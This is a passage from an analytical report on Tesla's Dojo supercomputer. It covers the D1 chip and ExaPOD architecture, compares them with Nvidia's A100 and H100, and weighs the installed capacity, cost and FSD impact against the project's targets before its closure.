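The engineers may also have left for reasons largely unrelated to Dojo's prospects. Their former boss was offering them senior roles in a new company when investors were eager to fund chip startups. Sun's move supports this explanation, because he left while Tesla was reviving Dojo. Other parts of Tesla were losing people too. Newsio's *Tesla exec leading development of chip tech and Dojo supercomputer is leaving* (2025) lists Milan Kovac, the head of engineering for the Optimus robot, and David Lau, a vice president of software engineering, among those who resigned or were dismissed that year. Musk said that some engineers would not join Tesla because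 they wanted to work on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of task.

The departures probably hastened a closure that Musk already had reasons to consider. Every engineer who left made it harder to develop two chips at once, and by July Musk was already looking for a way to merge them. His explanation can therefore be sincere without explaining why he acted in August, before Dojo 2 was finished. The case that the departures forced the closure would be much stronger if Bannon resigned before Musk gave the order, because Dojo would then have lost its leader as well as 20 of its staff. If Musk dismissed him, Bannon's exit was a result of the decision.

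## What Dojo achieved

Tesla built a working training computer around a chip that, when announced, could compete with Nvidia's best. But the computer entered production late and stayed far smaller than planned, and Tesla published no evidence that the computer improved FSD.

### From the D1 chip to the ExaPOD

Tesla's engineers explained the design in two talks in August 2022 at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, describes the D1 chip as a grid of 354 usable cores. Each core is a complete small processor with 1.25 MB of SRAM, circuits for multiplying matrices (most of the arithmetic in a neural network) and direct connections to the cores around it. Data moves from one core to the next in a single clock cycle. The chip has 440 MB of SRAM in total.

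A training tile holds 25 D1s, five by five, on a base about 12 inches across, along with 40 smaller chips that pass data in and out. Power enters from below and heat leaves from above, which keeps all four sides free for data. *Tesla Dojo*, an article published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis the day after AI Day in 2021, called the power delivery "extremely impressive" and rated the tile above anything from Nvidia or the AI chip startups in performance per unit. Cerebras, one of those startups, gets fast connections by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, whereas Tesla could test its D1s one by one and mount only those that worked.

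Tesla extended the grid by placing tiles edge to edge. Six tiles make a tray, two trays fill a cabinet, and ten cabinets make an ExaPOD, with 120 tiles, 3,000 D1 chips and more than a million cores. Its peak speed is about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations per second. To make so many cores work together, the engineers left out several standard processor features, such as the hardware that keeps different cores' copies of the same data consistent, and had Tesla's software do that work instead.

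### Fast connections and little memory

Each of a D1's four edges can send 2 TB per second, more than four times as much as all of an H100's links to the other GPUs in its server combined. Each side of a tile can send 4.5 TB per second to the next tile. At that speed, the 40 GB of gradients in the earlier example would cross in about 0.009 seconds, a tenth of the time they take between H100s in one server.

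Tesla gave up memory to get this. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM beside the chip, and a D1 has none. A whole tile has 11 GB of SRAM, which the 16-bit weights of a 5.5-billion-parameter network would fill, leaving no room for training data. Training with Adam commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a tile has room to train a network of only about 700 million parameters.

SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, published five days after the firm's enthusiastic first article, concluded that Tesla "simply doesn't have enough memory" for the huge networks it wanted to train. An ExaPOD has 1.3 TB of SRAM, while enough H100s to match its peak speed would have 88 TB of HBM.

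The second Hot Chips talk, Chang, Kurian and colleagues' *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, showed how Tesla meant to manage with so little. The machine stores one copy of the weights, split across the tiles, and gives each tile different training examples. Just before a layer runs, the tiles send one another their pieces, so that each briefly has all the weights for that layer. They compute the layer, discard the borrowed pieces and go on to the next layer, whose weights have been arriving in the meantime. For layers where it works better, two tiles share one copy of the weights, each computes part of the result, and they add the parts together. GPU clusters use similar methods, but slower links limit how finely they can divide the work.

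Tesla also devised an 8-bit number format for the D1, CFP8, that takes half the memory of 16-bit numbers, although the chip computes no faster with it. The D1 can also round numbers up or down at random, choosing the nearer value more often. Ordinary rounding would erase a very small change to a weight, but random rounding occasionally turns it into a full step, so the weight moves by about the right amount over many updates. This reduces the need for 32-bit master copies of the weights.

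Even with these methods, Tesla at first could not move data quickly enough to keep the D1s busy, according to TechInsights. Tesla added interface cards at the edges of the grid, each with 32 GB of HBM. An ExaPOD has about 13 TB of HBM, ten times its SRAM, but the HBM is slower to reach. Data may need about 30 steps to cross the grid. The cards can instead send it through an Ethernet switch in about four steps, but at only 50 GB per second per card.

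xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Details Disclosed in 2022 Foreshadow Cautious Comments* describes the cards as a sign of "a possible lack of forethought". This criticism is probably fair for the memory, which Tesla plans to change in Dojo 3, but not for the cards themselves, since Tesla had already shown interface processors at AI Day in 2021 as the link between the tiles and ordinary computers.

Video caused another bottleneck. Before a network can train on a clip, ordinary processors have to decompress it, correct the images and prepare the answers the network should learn. Chang and colleagues showed that one of Tesla's networks needed several times as much of this work as a single host computer could do, so they built network cards that let any number of extra computers feed the tiles. Tesla could then add memory, video processing or training chips separately, which is harder with standard GPU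 servers.

### The D1 against Nvidia's A100 and H100

Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The table compares their peak speeds on 16-bit numbers with the D1's, in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second).

| | D1 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 362 | 312 | 989 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Teraflops per watt | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
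| Main memory | 440 MB SRAM | 80 GB HBM | 80 GB HBM |

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 teraflops, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips weights set to zero in a regular pattern. According to Nvidia's technical description, sparsity doubles the speed, so the H100 reaches about 989 teraflops without it. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists speeds with and without sparsity. Some accounts put the D1 at 376 teraflops, but Tesla's engineers put it at 362, with 354 of the chip's 360 cores in use.

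The D1 thus delivered 16 percent more performance per watt than the A100, and the H100 delivered 56 percent more than the D1. Tesla had claimed at AI Day that Dojo would deliver 1.3 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's GPUs and four times the performance at the same cost. The per-watt claim is somewhat high but not absurd if Tesla meant the A100. The H100 doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers and the D1 does not, so the H100 is more than five times as fast as the D1 at that precision.

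Tesla lost its advantage because Dojo was delayed. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, from June 2023, reports that Tesla was supposed to expand production several times in 2022 but failed each time because of faults in the chip and the rest of the system. If Tesla had kept to its schedule, Dojo would have competed mainly with the A100, but by the time Dojo entered production, Tesla was installing H100s. In August 2023, Tesla switched on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which had the same peak speed as nine ExaPODs.

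Peak speed is an upper limit, and no chip reaches it in real training. SemiAnalysis thought Dojo might come closer to its limit than GPUs did, because the image-recognition networks Tesla was training leave much of a GPU idle. To match an H100, however, a D1 would have to use 2.7 times as large a share of its peak speed. If the H100 reached 30 percent, the D1 would need 82 percent, which is hard to believe because Tesla had trouble supplying the chip with data. To match the H100 per watt, the D1 would need 47 percent, which is more plausible. There is no independent measurement of how quickly Dojo trained Tesla's networks.

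SemiAnalysis also considered the D1 unsuitable for large language models, which need to read large amounts of memory quickly. This mattered little while Tesla was training moderately sized image networks. But Chang and colleagues said in 2022 that the number of parameters in Tesla's networks was growing exponentially, so Dojo risked becoming less suitable for driving software too.

### How much Dojo Tesla installed

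In 2023, Tesla planned to have 13 exaflops of Dojo capacity running by the end of the year and 100 exaflops by the end of 2024, according to TechInsights. xpu.pub gives October 2024 as the date for the larger target. Zafar's *Elon Musk Forced To Compete With NVIDIA With AI Supercomputer* mentions a prediction of 30 exaflops by February 2024. By then Musk had seen the first production results, and in July 2024 he forecast only about 8,000 H100 equivalents for Dojo 1 by the end of the year.

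The table converts these figures using peak 16-bit speeds. It also includes an order for 10,000 D1 chips that Taiwan's *Economic Daily* reported in September 2023, according to TechPowerUp. Neither Tesla nor TSMC confirmed it.

| Plan or report | Exaflops | D1 chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ExaPOD | 1.1 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Reported order for 2024 | 3.6 | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Musk's forecast for the end of 2024 | 7.9 | 22,000 | 8,000 |
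| Target for the end of 2023 | 13 | 36,000 | 13,000 |
| Prediction for February 2024 | 30 | 83,000 | 30,000 |
| Target for late 2024 | 100 | 276,000 | 101,000 |

TechInsights equated 100 exaflops with "more than 25,000" H100s. This is correct only at the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, which is four times its ordinary 16-bit speed. At the 16-bit speed, Musk's July 2024 forecast was 8 percent of the target Tesla had set the year before. The reported order of 10,000 chips would have supplied less than 4 percent of that target, which suggests that Tesla had given up on it by the autumn of 2023.

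Tesla installed some Dojo hardware. In December 2023, Ludlow and Gurman reported that the company had recently put equipment in a central location in Palo Alto, California, and that Dojo had relied on several data centres. In July 2024, Musk posted photographs of installed machines, which Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster*. He called the planned capacity "Not massive, but not trivial either".

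Tesla does not appear to have confirmed that it reached 8,000 H100 equivalents, and its later figures do not show whether it did. Its Cortex data centre had about 50,000 H100s at the end of 2024. After growing by nearly a third, Cortex would account for almost all of the 67,000 H100 equivalents that Tesla had in mid-2025. Either that total covers only Cortex, which seems more likely, or Tesla had very little Dojo capacity.

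Even 8,000 H100 equivalents would have been only 9 percent of the total of about 90,000 that, Zafar reports, Tesla was aiming for by the end of 2024. Musk said Tesla also had roughly 40,000 of its AI4 car computers working alongside the Nvidia GPUs in what he called the training loop. So Tesla was already using its car chips in the data centre a year before he gave up Dojo for them, although he did not say what part of the training they did.

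### Effect on FSD

Musk said in June 2023 that Dojo had been running useful tasks for a few months. When Tesla closed the project, InsideEVs wrote that Dojo had helped train the software for Autopilot, FSD and the Optimus robot. Neither statement specifies which networks Dojo trained, how long the work took or whether the results were better than Tesla would have got by spending the same money on GPUs.

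Tesla was more specific about Cortex. Its *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* to shareholders credited Cortex with helping to enable version 13 of FSD, which it said had 4.2 times as much training data, higher-resolution video and half the delay between a camera image and the car's response. On the accompanying earnings call, Musk called Cortex "a significant contributor to FSD advancement," according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that Tesla's report did not mention Dojo.

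Version 13 brought new data, new software and better video at the same time, so the claim about Cortex is not a measurement either. But Tesla had promoted Dojo for years and would have had good reason to advertise an FSD release that depended on it. Dojo may still have helped indirectly, since every job it ran left Nvidia GPUs free for other work. It had less than a tenth of Tesla's computing power, so its effect on how the cars drove was probably too small to notice.

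### The $500 billion estimate and the "long shot"

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2023 that Dojo could add $500 billion or more to Tesla's market value. The estimate depended on self-driving, since the bank's analysts expected Dojo to help Tesla earn money sooner from robotaxis and from software and services. They were valuing that business, which would have been worth as much if Tesla had trained the software on Nvidia's chips.

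SemiAnalysis had made a similar argument in August 2021. With only 3,000 chips planned, Tesla could not recover the cost of developing the D1 and its unusual packaging the way a chip company would. But the market for self-driving cars was worth trillions, so if Dojo brought robotaxis even six months closer, it would be "worth every penny they spend 10 times over". This is a good argument for buying a lot of computing power, but not in itself for designing a new chip. By the end of 2024, Tesla had bought six times as much capacity for Cortex as Musk expected from Dojo.

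Musk gave Dojo much lower odds of success than Morgan Stanley's figure might suggest. In January 2024 he called it a long shot and said success was "not something that is a high probability". The analyst at xpu.pub took this as an implicit admission that Tesla's earlier claims had been unrealistic, since the company had been planning for 100 exaflops less than a year before. Musk's remark does not necessarily contradict Morgan Stanley, because a small chance of an enormous gain can be worth a large investment, but it is hard to reconcile with the deployment targets, which made sense only if Tesla expected Dojo to work.

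Six months later, Musk was optimistic again. Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying in July 2024 that Tesla would "double down on Dojo" and saw a way to compete with Nvidia. He wanted to do this because demand for Nvidia's GPUs was so high that Nvidia could charge whatever customers would pay.

### Cost and bargaining power

There is no sign that Tesla got a better price from Nvidia because of Dojo. Musk's remarks about prices point to this defence of the project, since a company can save money with a chip worse than Nvidia's if it uses the chip to bargain for lower prices. But Tesla was in a poor position to bargain. During the shortage of 2023 and 2024, Nvidia could sell any GPU Tesla turned down to someone else, and Musk had said publicly that Tesla would take as many as Nvidia could deliver. Tesla could also have found an alternative supplier without designing a chip. The analyst at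 xpu.pub suggested buying from AMD or from one of two startups, Cerebras and Tenstorrent.

Dojo does not seem to have been cheap. Musk planned to spend more than $1 billion on it by the end of 2024, including research and development. If Tesla spent $1 billion and got the equivalent of 8,000 H100s, it paid $125,000 for each equivalent. Wccftech, reporting on a $500 million investment in Dojo in January 2024, estimated that the same money would buy about 10,000 H100s, at $50,000 each. On these figures, Dojo's computing power cost two and a half times as much as Nvidia's.

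The comparison is rough because Tesla has not published what it spent or confirmed what it installed. It is also somewhat unfair to Dojo, because Tesla would have spread the cost of the early design work over later generations. Tesla ended that possibility when it cancelled Dojo 2, and then also took the $238 million restructuring charge.

### The expertise Dojo left behind

*Tesla Shuts Down Dojo AI Supercomputer*, an article on the semiconductor blog Techovedas, argued that ambitious projects almost always produce useful innovations even when they fail, and cited Dojo's packaging, connections between chips, cooling and software as examples. Electrek was more critical and blamed the shutdown partly on Tesla's difficulty competing with Nvidia.

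The blog's defence has some merit. Tesla's engineers put a large training computer based on a new chip into production, which few companies outside the chip industry have done. Tesla also kept some of those engineers, including Shishuang Sun, to work on its later chips. But some of the technology came from outside Tesla. According to SemiAnalysis, another company licensed Tesla the circuits behind the D1's fast connections and developed the links between tiles.

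Tesla has lost much of its own staff's expertise to DensityAI. Bill Chang, one of DensityAI's founders, presented Dojo's system design at Hot Chips. Another founder, Ben Floering, co-wrote *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma et al., 2023), the team's fullest published account of the D1. Investors evidently value that experience.
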